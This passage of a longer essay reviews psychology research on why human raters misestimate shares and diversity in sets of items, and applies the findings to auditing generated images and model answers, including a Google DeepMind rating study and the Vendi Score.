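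All of these experiments made counting hard, through short displays, hundreds of dots or instructions not to count. A rater with eight pictures and no time limit should do much better. The results apply more directly when the grid is large, when raters hurry because they are paid by the set, or when the category is hard to see.

### Turning an impression into a number

An estimate can be wrong because the rater misperceived the set or because they turned a reasonable impression into the wrong number. Landy and colleagues separate three stages: the information that reaches a person, the perception they form from it, and the answer they give. In a survey about a country's population, errors can enter at any of the three. When a whole set is on the screen, the first stage is no longer a source of error, at least if the question is about the set and not the model that produced it.

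Ueda's task shows one way to isolate perception. The students never gave a number, so their errors can't come from translating an impression into a number. Rescaling toward 50% can't explain the errors either, because it moves 67% closer to 50% but never below it. That leaves noise in what the students saw, how they classified it and how they chose between two buttons.

Choosing between two sets has the same advantage, since rescaling doesn't change which share looks larger. Noise can still cause mistakes when the two shares are close. The choice also doesn't show how large the difference is, which an auditor will often want to know.

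Survey estimates can be far off when people have no set in view. According to a Gallup poll that Landy and colleagues cite, Americans thought that more than 20% of the population was lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure seemed closer to 3%. Landy and colleagues reanalysed two public datasets with estimates from 14 countries and found the same curve as in laboratory tasks. The curve accounted for most of the error, whichever group the question was about, although journalists and many scholars have blamed such errors on fear of particular groups or on how often those groups appear in the media. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, a summary of this work for the Psychonomic Society, Weisberg adds that the data gave no reason to assume an additional bias about a specific group.

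*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Rescaling explained much of the systematic error, and did so far better than attitudes to particular groups. People made the same errors about groups that pose no threat, such as Americans who have a valid passport or a washing machine.

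Average estimates from a 2022 YouGov poll, which asked Americans about the sizes of 43 groups, illustrate the argument. Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* reports two more of the results, for residents of New York City and for Black Americans. New Yorkers are 3% of the population, but the average estimate was 30%. If the fixed point is 50%, the log-odds model gives that estimate with a slope of 0.24. The last column of the table uses the same slope for the other groups.

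| Group | True share | Average estimate | Log-odds model, slope 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of New York City | 3% | 30% | 30% (used to set the slope) |
| Gay and lesbian people | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual people | 4% | 29% | 32% |
| Transgender people | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |
| Black people | 12% | 41% | 38% |

New Yorkers and gay and lesbian people have the same true share, and respondents' average estimate was also the same for both. A slope taken from the question about New Yorkers predicts the average estimate for each of the other groups to within three points. Five averages are not a proper test, and the true shares are rounded, but these results make it hard to treat the 41% estimate for Black Americans as evidence about attitudes to them.

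A slope of 0.24 is very low. Under the rescaling account, this may be because nobody has seen a random sample of the whole country, so people rely heavily on their expectations. Similarly, in a single US survey, Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to overestimate the share of people of colour in their city than in their neighbourhood, and more likely still for their state and the nation. The respondent's own group also mattered, with people of colour overestimating the size of their own group more often. Greater uncertainty about distant places explains the differences between areas better than the differences between groups. A rater looking at a set of outputs is in a better position than someone judging their own neighbourhood, so survey slopes shouldn't be used to predict or correct ratings of outputs.

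Teaching people what percentages mean doesn't necessarily improve their estimates. In 2025 YouGov gave half of 3,906 Americans a short text before each question, explaining for example that 20% of adults is one in five, or about as many people as live in California and Illinois together. Those who read it gave lower estimates for all five groups they were asked about than those who didn't. Their estimates were more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and their average error was higher. In the log-odds model, the text seems to have lowered the fixed point without bringing the slope closer to 1. Warning raters that people overestimate small shares could have the same effect.

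### The dispute over minorities

Rescaling treats a minority like any other small share. A competing explanation is that unusual people attract attention. *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups in perception and memory* (Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues, 2022) reports 12 experiments with 942 participants. Members of the minority and the majority alike overestimated the presence of minority members, both in what they were looking at and in what they remembered. The researchers call this an "illusion of diversity".

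Some of the experiments used images masked so that people had difficulty becoming aware of them. Pictures of minority members had priority in reaching awareness. This is evidence of an effect that occurs before people choose a number, so rescaling of answers can't produce it. The experiments don't show how much of the error in an estimated share comes from that early stage.

For more direct evidence about attention, Khaw, Kranton and Huettel (2021) tracked where people looked while briefly viewing groups of men and women (*Oversampling of minority categories drives misperceptions of group compositions*). Within fractions of a second, people looked disproportionately often at members of the less common gender. The more they did this, the larger and more variable their errors in estimating the group's makeup were. The same people made the same errors with natural scenes, so the errors don't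 require prejudice or anything special about faces.

The link between oversampling and the errors is a correlation, although the paper's title states that oversampling drives them. A lopsided group may be hard to judge, which could lead people both to look longer at the rare items and to make larger errors. If steering people's gaze in an experiment also shifted their estimates, that would be stronger evidence that oversampling causes the errors.

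Attention and rescaling are hard to tell apart at small shares because they make similar predictions. If each member of the minority counts double in the viewer's impression, the odds double and 10% becomes 18%. Rescaling with a slope of 0.6 and a fixed point of 50% gives 21%, and few experiments could separate the two. The predictions differ clearly at 45%, where double counting gives 62% and rescaling gives 47%, because rescaling can never move a minority's estimated share above 50%.

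Kardosh and Sklar (2026) use this difference in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a reply to Guay and colleagues. In two of the 2022 experiments, 45% of the faces shown were Black, and participants' average estimates were significantly above 50%. A person who expects a minority to make up between 0% and 50% of a group, and who rescales toward that expectation, could not give such an estimate.

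This is a good argument against rescaling as the whole explanation. The log-odds equation can still fit the data if the fixed point can take any value, but with a slope of 0.6, reporting 45% as 55% requires a fixed point of 69%. It's hard to see why anyone would expect 69% of faces to be Black.

The same result is hard to explain with the simplest version of the attention account, in which people notice minority members because they are rare. When 45 faces in a hundred are Black and 55 are White, the Black faces are hardly rare. Kardosh and Sklar suggest that minorities may stay salient even when they are numerous. That would mean people use their knowledge of society when they view the display, and the evidence for this is the most disputed part of the research.

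In the fifth experiment of a 2022 study, White Americans estimated the proportions of Black and White faces in displays where one group or the other was the minority. They overestimated the minority in both cases, but by more when it was Black. The researchers took this as a sign that knowing which group is a minority in society adds to the effect of being rare on the screen.

Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, noticed that the faces appeared on a white background, where darker faces stand out more regardless of what people know about society. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using a white background in one version and a black one in the other. The difference between Black and White minorities depended on the background, and they report that changing basic visual features could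 reverse it. They found the same pattern with another 195 people when they replaced the faces with dark and light grey discs.

Discs have no ethnicity, so the larger error for Black faces in the fifth experiment is not good evidence that social knowledge affects estimates. The experiments show that contrast is enough to produce the difference, but they leave open whether social knowledge would add anything if contrast were equal. Gayet and colleagues still regard it as well established that people overestimate whatever is less common, including blue marbles among red ones.

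Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin (2022) defended the social interpretation later that month in *Reply to Gayet et al*. Kardosh and Sklar now cite a preregistered replication of the fifth experiment, which again found a larger error when Black faces made up 25% of the set than when the other group's faces did. The replication is evidence that the result was not a fluke, but it can settle the argument about contrast only if the two kinds of face stood out equally from their background.

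Kardosh and Sklar also cite the asymmetry as evidence against rescaling. Americans should expect White faces to be common and Black faces to be less so. If the fixed points are 70% and 30% and the slope is 0.6, rescaling turns a true 25% into 42% for White faces and 27% for Black faces, which is the opposite of what participants reported. Rescaling alone therefore doesn't explain the asymmetry, but contrast might, and a person can rescale and be swayed by contrast at the same time. Contrast could in principle also explain the estimate above one half for a true share of 45%. That finding is evidence against pure rescaling whatever its cause, but it supports the social account only if contrast can be ruled out.

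The surveys analyzed by Guay and colleagues show that most errors about national populations can be explained without appealing to anything about particular groups. But respondents had no group in front of them, so the surveys can't test whether people see a display correctly. A good fit to a curve doesn't identify the cause either. Kardosh and Sklar accept that both mechanisms may predict similar survey answers and that both probably contribute. For example, people who live east of the Mississippi are unlikely to stand out as unusual, so rescaling better explains errors about them.

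A third account adds perceived threat as a cause of overestimation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* describes research by Ponce de Leon, Rifkin and Larrick, who found that people may exaggerate the presence of a group that seems to threaten their values, even when it is clearly outnumbered. This account predicts that two raters with different politics will see different shares in the same set. The rescaling account predicts this difference only if the raters also differ in their certainty or expectations, and the contrast account doesn't predict it.

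One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Participants would see equal numbers of displays with 45% and 55% Black faces, on backgrounds that make both kinds of face stand out equally, and would say only which group was larger. Rescaling toward one half can't change which group they choose, and contrast would no longer favour either group. If people still chose the Black faces too often, the most likely remaining explanation would be attention to a socially known minority. Repeating the task with grey discs in the same proportions would measure how often people make the mistake without any social cue.

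Evidence is mixed on whether correcting people's estimates changes their opinions. In another of the 2022 experiments, participants who learned the true share of a minority supported diversity policies more than those who relied on their impressions. In its 2025 experiment, YouGov told people the true sizes of groups and found very little effect on their views about gun control or bathroom access for transgender people. But those are long-standing political issues, and raters may hold their opinions about a grid of generated images of doctors less firmly.

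For pictures from a model, errors in the estimated share are hardest to predict near an even split. If women are 10% of a set, rescaling and attention to rare items both raise the estimate. If they are 45%, rescaling keeps the estimate just under half, but extra attention could make women look like the majority. Contrast with the background can raise or lower the estimate, and it varies across a model's pictures. If the model tends to draw women in bright clothes and men in dark suits, the women may stand out on one web page and the men on another, so the background colour of the rating form could affect the estimate.

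## Estimating frequency after reading items one by one

A rater can look back and forth across a grid of pictures while judging it, but twenty written answers take minutes to read, and by the end the rater has to judge most of them from memory. Psychologists have two main accounts of how people estimate frequency from memory. One is that people keep a rough record of how often things occur without trying to, in which case a rater's estimate should follow the true count fairly closely. The other is that people infer how common something is from how easily examples come to mind, in which case the estimate will be too high for whatever is most memorable.

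### Recording frequency without effort

Hasher and Zacks proposed in 1979 that people store information about frequency automatically, with little attention and without intending to. Much of the evidence comes from lists of words. In *The processing of frequency information by adults*, Attig and Hasher (1980) played adults a list in which words occurred up to seven times each. Groups with average ages of 22, 43 and 68 were equally sensitive to the differences in frequency, and knowing about the test beforehand didn't help. In *The processing of frequency information*, Hasher and Chromiak (1977) found that second graders did as well as adults. In their second study, young adults didn't improve with practice or with feedback on their accuracy.

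Zacks, Hasher and Sanft (1982), in *Automatic encoding of event frequency*, also found no benefit from practice. Hasher and Zacks (1984) reviewed such results in *Automatic processing of fundamental information* and concluded that instructions, age and ability don't affect how people store frequency either. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) describes how later tests led Hasher and Zacks to revise their theory in 2002. The revised theory holds that people inevitably record the frequency of events they attend to, so a rater who skims an answer may not record it.

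If this holds for model outputs, warning raters what they will have to estimate, or training them with feedback, would do little to improve their memory. But a warning would let them keep a tally on paper, so they would not need to rely on memory.

Frequency is easier to judge for repeated words than for answers, because every occurrence of "table" is the same word. Twenty answers about rent control all differ, so the rater has to decide what each one argues before counting.

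### The famous-names experiment

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common a class of things is by how easily instances come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. People can also judge how easily instances would come to mind without recalling them. In one study, 28 people had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the average number that people actually named. The heuristic fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

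To test this, Tversky and Kahneman gave Stanford students a task much like a rater's. The students heard a recorded list of 39 names, one every two seconds, and were told only to listen attentively. There were four lists, two of entertainers and two of other public figures. One list of each kind had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. The very famous names included Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor, and the less famous ones included William Fulbright and Lana Turner. The first names always made the person's sex clear, so errors could not come from misclassifying names.

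For each list, one group then wrote down all the names they could remember, and another group judged whether the list contained more men or more women. The 86 people who recalled names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Of the 99 people who judged the lists, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

Memorability can therefore reverse a judgment about what a list contains, but a modest advantage was enough here, since famous names made up 49% of each list and 59% of the names people recalled. Participants chose only between "more men" and "more women", so the experiment doesn't show how far off a percentage estimate would have been. Because different people did the recalling and the judging, it also can't show that the listeners who remembered more famous women were the ones who thought there were more women. Raters usually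 know the question before they start, which may help them more than it helped people judging repeated words, because raters can sort each answer as they read it.

People also tend to overestimate how often two things occur together when they already associate them. Tversky and Kahneman describe a 1967 experiment in which Chapman showed people every pairing of two sets of words equally often. People judged "bacon–eggs" more frequent than "bacon–tiger", even though Chapman had told them they would have to report the frequencies. In Tversky and Kahneman's own version, 68 people heard 20 word pairs two or three times each and judged related pairs, such as "knife–fork", more frequent than unrelated pairs that had occurred equally often. A rater who reads twenty stories to see how often the nurse is a woman might likewise overestimate the number because the pairing is familiar, though these experiments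 tested word pairs rather than stories.

### Causes of death

Availability became the usual explanation for errors about real-world frequencies after a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues of how people judge the frequency of causes of death in the United States. Some participants judged which of two causes was more common, and others estimated the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones such as stroke and diabetes. The students' average estimate was that motor vehicle accidents killed about 350 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was about 1.5. The online essay *Availability*, from Read the Sequences, adds that participants thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common.

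Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that people recall roughly the same number of cases whatever a cause of death's true frequency, which would make their estimates differ too little between rare and common causes. They also argued that dramatic deaths are easier to recall than quiet ones. Hertwig and colleagues point out that neither Lichtenstein's group nor later researchers had tested specific predictions from this explanation. Hertwig's group first gave 45 German students the 106 pairs of causes from the original study. The students picked the more common cause 71.2% of the time, close to the original 73.7%.

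They then compared four explanations of how people might make these choices, using the causes of death and separate lists of cancers and infections. Two predicted the choices about equally well. In one, people recall actual cases among family, friends and acquaintances. In the other, people have a broadly accurate record of frequencies but pull their estimates toward the average, much like the rescaling they show with dots. Predicted choice percentages typically differed from actual ones by 19.8 points for recall and 20.5 for the record, compared with 26.6 for a measure of how easily people process a cause's name and 29.2 for a rule that used only category averages.

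Which account fit better depended on the list. For cancers, recall best explained the judgments of 22 of the 31 people the researchers could classify, while for infections the record best explained those of 17 of 26. The researchers suggest that people switch between strategies. Recall was also a better guide to the national figures than Lichtenstein and colleagues had assumed. The number of deaths people could remember among those they knew rose with the national figures, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

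Hertwig and colleagues also questioned whether the overestimation of rare causes was a bias. If estimates are about as spread out as the true figures but match them imperfectly, the rarest causes will on average get estimates higher than their true figures, and the causes with the lowest estimates will on average have true figures higher than those estimates. People seemed to overestimate rare causes when the researchers predicted the estimates from the true figures, but to underestimate them when the researchers predicted the true figures from the same estimates.

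Random error could account for many of the wrong choices too. The researchers used the spread of people's estimates to predict how many would pick the rarer cause in each pair. The predicted error rates correlated at 0.84 with the actual rates and were higher in 77% of pairs. The two curves were not perfect mirror images, so random error may not explain the whole pattern of over- and underestimation, but that pattern is weak evidence for availability in particular. The famous-names experiment is better evidence, because the researchers controlled what each listener heard and gave the famous names to women in half the lists and to men in the other half.

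The two accounts conflict less than their history suggests. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that people can sometimes use a kind of frequency counter. They expected people to try recalling specific occurrences when there were few, and to use a vaguer sense of association when there were many, when the items were hard to tell apart or when a long time had passed. A rater who has just read six distinct answers may be able to recall them one by one, but after forty similar answers, general impressions probably matter more.

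### Vivid examples and stated figures

Journalists often illustrate an issue with a few interviews, and researchers have tested whether such examples outweigh the statistics in the same story. *What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters* cites work by Brosius and Bathelt (1994), among others, in which interviews with ordinary people changed how audiences saw an issue even when the story gave accurate figures, which sometimes contradicted the interviews. In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), Gibson and Zillmann tested versions of a magazine report on carjacking, with examples that ranged from minimally to extremely distorted and figures that were either precise or imprecise. The vox pop paper cites their work as evidence that examples change how severe an issue seems.

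An experiment by Zerback and Fawzi used material closer to a set of answers on a disputed policy. A fairly small number of online comments considerably changed people's estimates of public support for evicting violent immigrants.

Other experiments found that statistics matter, or that examples matter less. *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000) kept the examples constant and added statistics that agreed with them, statistics that conflicted with them, or none. The statistics substantially affected judgments. *Effects of Media Exemplars on the Perception of Social Issues* (2016) tested opinions on conflicts between street vendors and urban enforcement officers in China, a subject on which people already had strong beliefs. It did not find the usual difference between groups that saw different examples, only a weaker effect that faded with time.

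So examples can shift a judgment without making figures useless. Showing raters the true count beside the answers would probably help, but it might not cancel the impression left by the most striking answers. Participants in the experiments judged a public they couldn't see from examples that someone else had chosen, whereas a rater who describes a set has read all of it. The findings apply more directly when the rater goes on to judge the model from a few of its answers.

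### One voice, repeated

People can also mistake repetition by one person for agreement among many. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, showed 177 students comments that supposedly came from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. Some students read one comment from Jim in favour of preserving open space, some read three such comments from Jim, and others read the same three comments, one each from Jim, Mark and John. They then estimated how many of the state's homeowners agreed. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three from Jim and 72% after three from different people. Two more comments from Jim therefore raised the estimate about 60% as much as two from other people.

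Weaver and colleagues report that, averaged across their studies, one person repeating an opinion was 90% as influential as three people. That figure compares final ratings, not increases in ratings. By the same measure, a single comment from Jim was already 79% as influential as three people (a rating of 57 versus 72).

To rule out the possibility that people assumed Jim wouldn't keep making the point unless others agreed, the researchers showed 305 students an email from a member of a fictitious Belgian party. Some saw the message once, while others saw it three times because of what looked like a quirk in the email software. On average, those who saw it once estimated support within the party at 38%, and those who saw it three times estimated 44%. The difference remained among the 271 people who correctly reported that the message had one author and, where relevant, that the copies were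 identical. In another experiment, people who had read three comments from one person recognised words related to the topic faster, relative to neutral words, than people who had read one comment. This suggests that repetition makes an opinion more familiar and that people take the familiarity as a sign of wide support.

Knowing a group's opinion beforehand kept repetition from affecting people's estimates, but only briefly. Repetition had no effect on estimates for the Republican Party, whose position students already knew. Princeton students knew that most of their peers opposed professional schools, and one student's repeated support for the schools did not affect their immediate judgments either. But after they spent about five minutes reading a science article, students who had seen three comments from that person rated overall support at 4.4 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for those who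 had seen one.

In a set of model outputs, the equivalent of Jim is a single answer that makes the same point three times, which should count once. Three nearly identical answers should count three times, because each is a separate output and the repetition reflects a real tendency of the model.

### Categories and order

The categories on a rating form can change the estimate even if the rater remembers everything equally well. Fiedler and Armbruster reported in 1994 that a category seems more frequent when people estimate its parts separately. Rescaling offers a simple explanation, since the inflated estimates for two small parts can add up to more than the estimate for the whole.

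Suppose 20% of the outputs in a set oppose a policy. The table applies the log-odds model with a slope of 0.6 and assumes, for illustration, that raters expect all the categories on the form to be equally common. When the form splits one side into two categories, each contains half of that side's outputs.

| Categories on the form | Total estimate for opponents |
|---|---|
| For, against | 30% |
| For, against on cost, against on principle | 34% |
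| Fully for, for with changes, against | 25% |

The answers are the same in each row, but splitting the opponents instead of the supporters raises the opponents' estimated share by nine points. A form that lists five kinds of criticism and one kind of praise could therefore make a set look more critical than it is.

The order of items also affects frequency judgments. In *Retrieval of item frequency information in a continuous memory task*, Hockley (1984) had people judge how often items had appeared in a long series. Accuracy depended largely on how many other items had come since the last appearance, and it fell as the number of appearances rose. Tversky and Kahneman cite two studies from 1969 in which repeated items seemed more frequent when other items came between the repetitions. In their own experiment with word pairs, they put filler pairs at the start and end of the list because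 position can affect memory. A developer can shuffle a model's answers differently for each rater, as with pictures in a grid, but can't add filler to them.

### Twenty answers on a disputed policy

None of these experiments used a model's outputs, so applying their results to someone rating those outputs is an inference. Suppose a model answers "Should the city cap rents?" twenty times. Sixteen answers calmly support a cap in a paragraph each, and four (20%) oppose it at length and in heated language. Leaving aside the rater's own politics, what share of the answers will the rater say oppose the cap?

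If heated answers have the same advantage in recall over calm ones that famous names had over less famous ones, the rater will recall about 65% of the heated answers and 42% of the calm ones. The rater would then remember 2.6 opponents and 6.7 supporters, which would suggest that opponents make up 28%. A rater who had kept an accurate record but rescaled it toward 50% with a slope of 0.6 would say 30%. The two errors lead to overestimates of about the same size, so an answer near 30% wouldn't show which one the rater had made.

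A small experiment could separate them by keeping the split at sixteen to four but making four of the supporting answers heated and all the opposing ones calm. The recalled share of opponents would then fall to 18%, while the rescaled record would still give 30%. Any difference between the two versions of the set would measure the effect of length and tone.

Length could add to the error in two ways. If each heated answer is three times as long as a calm one, the opponents supply 43% of the text, and a rater who judges by the amount of text will greatly overestimate their share. A long answer also has room to repeat its main objection, and the results for Jim suggest that repetition will make the objection seem more widespread. It is hard to say how large that effect would be, because Weaver and colleagues asked about the opinions of people outside the set.

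The rater is still unlikely to think opponents are the majority, since a heated answer would have to be four times as memorable as a calm one. This mistake is more likely when the set is nearly even. If nine answers oppose the cap, four of them heated, and eleven calmly support it, then at the same recall rates the rater will remember an average of 4.7 opposing answers and 4.6 supporting ones. A model that usually splits its answers about evenly will often produce sets like this, and a rater could easily name the wrong side as the majority.

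The spacing results suggest that the four heated answers will seem more numerous if they are scattered through the set than if they come in a row, though those results concern repetitions of the same item. A delay may also make the estimate less accurate. A rater who knows that this model normally supports rent caps might at first discount the repeated objections, as the Princeton students did, but stop discounting them a few minutes later. Asking for the estimate right after the last answer, before the rater starts another set, would avoid that delay.

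## Judging diversity in sets of images

People can see a whole grid of pictures at once, unlike a series of written answers. They can then take in some properties of the group without studying each member, an ability psychologists call ensemble perception or ensemble coding. *People perception and stereotype-based responding* (Persson, Falbén and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a form of compression, in which the visual system reduces many similar items to a summary such as their average or spread.

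Diversity depends on how spread out a set is, and experiments with faces suggest that people get only a rough idea of this from a glance. A developer who shows raters a grid and asks how varied it looks therefore may not be able to rely on their answers. Raters of generated images do much better when they know which attribute to judge and count the kinds they see before answering.

### The spread of a group at a glance

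Phillips, Slepian and Hughes (2018), in *Perceiving Groups*, showed students four computer-generated faces for two seconds, then four more, and asked whether the second group was more or less diverse than the first. In one experiment the faces ranged from Black to White in seven steps, and in another from feminine to masculine. In a third they ranged from submissive to dominant, and the students judged which group was more hierarchical instead. In each experiment, 30 students made 100 judgments each. The two groups never had the same spread, so guessing would be right half the time.

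Later experiments made the task harder. Some showed the first group for only a fifth of a second, too short for the eyes to move from face to face. One of these followed the faces with a scrambled image, so that students couldn't keep inspecting them in visual memory. Another removed differences in colour and brightness.

| How students saw the faces | Racial diversity | Gender diversity | Hierarchy |
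|---|---|---|---|
| First group for 2 seconds | 64.1% correct | 60.5% | 54.3% |
| First group for 0.2 seconds | 61.3% | 55.4% | 53.8% |
| 0.2 seconds, then a scrambled image | 62.9% | 54.3% | 51.2% (no better than chance) |
| 2 seconds, grey and equally bright | 58.9% | 53.0% | not tested |

Phillips and colleagues call the judgments of diversity accurate, meaning reliably better than chance. Most conditions had about 3,000 judgments, enough to make even a small advantage over guessing statistically clear. An auditor would still find 64% disappointing, since it means more than one comparison in three was judged wrongly. Larger differences were easier to judge. The fitted model for race predicts that students would be right about 80% of the time if the gap in spread were one scale step larger than average.

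Slower answers were no more accurate. When judging race, students who saw the first group for two seconds did only slightly better than those who saw it for a fifth of a second. Asking raters to look longer at a grid therefore probably won't improve their answers much unless they also change their method.

Students were correct about 76% of the time when they judged a group's average dominance, but 54% of the time when they judged its hierarchy, which depends on how much dominance varies within the group. A rater who looks quickly at a set may therefore learn what the people in it are typically like but little about how much they differ.

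The instructions for the first experiment also told the students what to look for, explaining that an all-Black or all-White group was not diverse and a mixed one was. Such guidance may matter. Persson and colleagues showed people four faces of the same sex for a quarter of a second, followed by a word such as "nurse" or "hammer". People's speed and accuracy depended on how typically feminine or masculine the faces were if they had to judge whether the word fitted the group's stereotype, but not if they only had to classify the word. The experiment tested how typical the faces looked, not how much they varied, but it suggests that someone who checks a grid of images for malformed hands may not form a useful impression of its diversity.

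The spread of a group is also different from the number of kinds in it. Phillips and colleagues measured true diversity by the standard deviation of the faces' positions on the scale. A group with two faces at each end of the scale has a standard deviation about a third larger than a group of four faces spaced evenly along it, but the second group has twice as many kinds of face. A student who chose the second group as more diverse would have given a reasonable answer that the study counted as an error.

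"Diverse" doesn't mean quite the same as "different from each other". When 112 students rated single groups on both, the ratings correlated at 0.67. The researchers also warn that many Americans take racial diversity to mean the presence of people who aren't White, so a rater could call an all-Black group diverse.

### Reference sets with a known answer

In November 2025, Albuquerque and colleagues, nearly all at Google DeepMind, published a test of whether people can tell which of two sets of generated images is more diverse. They built reference sets from ten concept-attribute pairs, such as flowers and colour, animals and background, or buildings and style. For each pair, they generated 24 images with Google's Imagen 3, using prompts such as "A photorealistic image of a yellow begonia".

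The 24 images formed three sets of eight. For flowers, one set showed roses in eight colours, another showed red flowers of eight species, and the last showed eight species, each in a different colour. Raters saw two sets side by side and judged whether the left or right set was more diverse or both were equally diverse. They could also answer that they were unable to say.

When the form named only the concept, raters gave the expected answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four and 26.7% for sets of eight. When it also named the attribute, these rates rose to 82.5% and 53.3%. In another version, raters first counted the different values of the attribute in each set, such as different colours, and accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%.

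The researchers conclude that people judge diversity no better than chance when nobody defines the attribute. This is true of the scores, but the raters may still have seen how varied the images were. The next table shows how a rater who saw every flower perfectly would score if they judged variety as a whole and the answer key considered only colour.

| Sets compared | Expected answer | Answer based on overall variety |
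|---|---|---|
| Roses in eight colours, or red flowers of eight species | The roses | Equal, or either set |
| Eight species in eight colours, or red flowers of eight species | Eight species in eight colours | Eight species in eight colours |
| Eight species in eight colours, or roses in eight colours | Equal | Eight species in eight colours |

If the three comparisons were equally common, this rater would score 33% by answering "equal" to the first, or 50% on average by picking one of its sets at random. The raters actually scored just under 33%. People with excellent perception could have scored that low, because nobody had told the raters which attribute their answers had to match. The low scores are good evidence that the question was ambiguous, but only weak evidence that people are bad at seeing diversity.

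The expected answer in the last row is partly an interpretation. The paper states that the red flowers and the flowers that vary in both respects should count as equally diverse, but it also expects the flowers that vary in both respects to be more diverse. The table is based on the assumption that the researchers meant the two sets with eight colours to be equally diverse.

The 53.3% score is harder to excuse, because these raters knew the attribute. Two of the three comparisons were also between a set with eight colours and a set with one, the largest difference possible in sets of eight. A rater who got all of those right but always picked a winner between the two equal sets would have scored 67%, again assuming equal numbers of each comparison. So the raters apparently made mistakes even when the difference was this large.

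Counting then raised accuracy by almost 25 points, so raters' errors can't have come mainly from being unable to see the attribute. More likely, other differences, such as the species of the flowers, had affected their overall impression. To count colours, a rater has to look at each flower and ignore its species. Raters' final answers also correlated strongly with their counts (0.88).

Counting also helps because it defines "more diverse" as having more kinds, however unevenly the pictures are spread among them. Ignoring evenness made no difference in the reference sets, where each set was meant to contain either one value of the attribute or a different value in every picture. It could matter when raters compare real models.

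### Errors in the labels

Some of the remaining mistakes may be in the labels used as correct answers. For example, every rater found three or four kinds of chair where the labels listed eight. The containers could cause a similar problem, because their eight materials include metal, stainless steel, copper and gold, as well as both porcelain and ceramic. A rater could reasonably treat the metals as one material and porcelain as a ceramic, and so count four materials instead of eight.

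That rater would still rank the varied containers above a set made of a single material. But when two sets are supposed to be equally diverse, small differences in how the materials look could lead the rater to count four materials in one set and five in the other, and so give an answer that is marked wrong.

The test had only ten pairs, so one or two ambiguous pairs could easily account for the difference between 77.9% and 82.5%. The improvement from counting is more reliable evidence, because the flaws in the labels affected raters whether or not they counted. It would be more convincing with many more pairs, and with labels based on what people see in the images instead of the words in the prompts.

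The reference sets are also much easier to compare than real outputs. A model rarely produces eight different colours for one prompt and a single colour for the next. Raters who can tell eight colours from one may have much more trouble telling five from four, particularly when some colours are hard to classify.

### Comparing five models

Albuquerque and colleagues used the counting form in their main study to compare Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1. A language model proposed pairs of concepts and attributes, such as an apple and its colour, and the researchers checked them and kept 86. Each image model produced 20 pictures per prompt, which the researchers combined at random into ten sets of eight. Raters compared every model with every other, with five raters for each comparison.

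The study collected 24,591 annotations, including those from the pilot tests, from 20 annotators. Applying the full design to all 86 pairs would take 43,000 annotations, so the researchers must have left out some comparisons or used fewer raters for some. With the final form, annotators took an average of 32 seconds per comparison, or two seconds per picture. Agreement was high, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of models.

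The researchers took the most common answer for each comparison and combined the ten comparisons for each concept into one result. They then tested whether one model in each pair had won significantly more concepts than the other. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, since neither was significantly worse than any other model. Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were not significantly better than any other model.

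Treating each concept as one result was sensible, because the ten sets for a concept reuse the same 20 pictures. Each picture appears in four sets on average, so an unusual batch of apple pictures affects several comparisons at once. Researchers can correct for that by adding concepts but not by adding raters. Dropping 12 of the 86 concepts at random didn't change the conclusions, but with far fewer concepts, some differences between models were no longer significant.

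The accuracy of these ratings is unknown because there were no correct answers for the models' pictures to check them against, and high agreement between raters doesn't show that they were right. Most of the differences were also modest. Raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four in only about 24% of the comparisons used to test automatic measures.

### The Vendi Score

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often calculate diversity automatically. Most methods start by using a neural network to represent each image as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The Vendi Score, a widely used measure that Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, turns the embeddings of a set into one number.

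To calculate it for n images, one makes an n-by-n table of the similarity between every two images, where 1 means identical, and divides every entry by n. The table's eigenvalues, written λ, are numbers that summarise its structure. They add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the formula for entropy:

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Suppose a network treated all Labradors as identical and different breeds as completely unlike. The eigenvalues would then be the shares of the breeds, and the set with four Labradors and four other dogs would score 4, the same as a set with two dogs of each of four breeds. The score is therefore an effective number of kinds. It also accounts for partial similarity, so two images with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75, and two with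 a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22.

Albuquerque and colleagues checked how often raters had judged the set with the higher Vendi Score to be more diverse. Excluding comparisons that they called equal, raters did so about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure rose to about 80% for comparisons in which the raters' counts differed by more than four.

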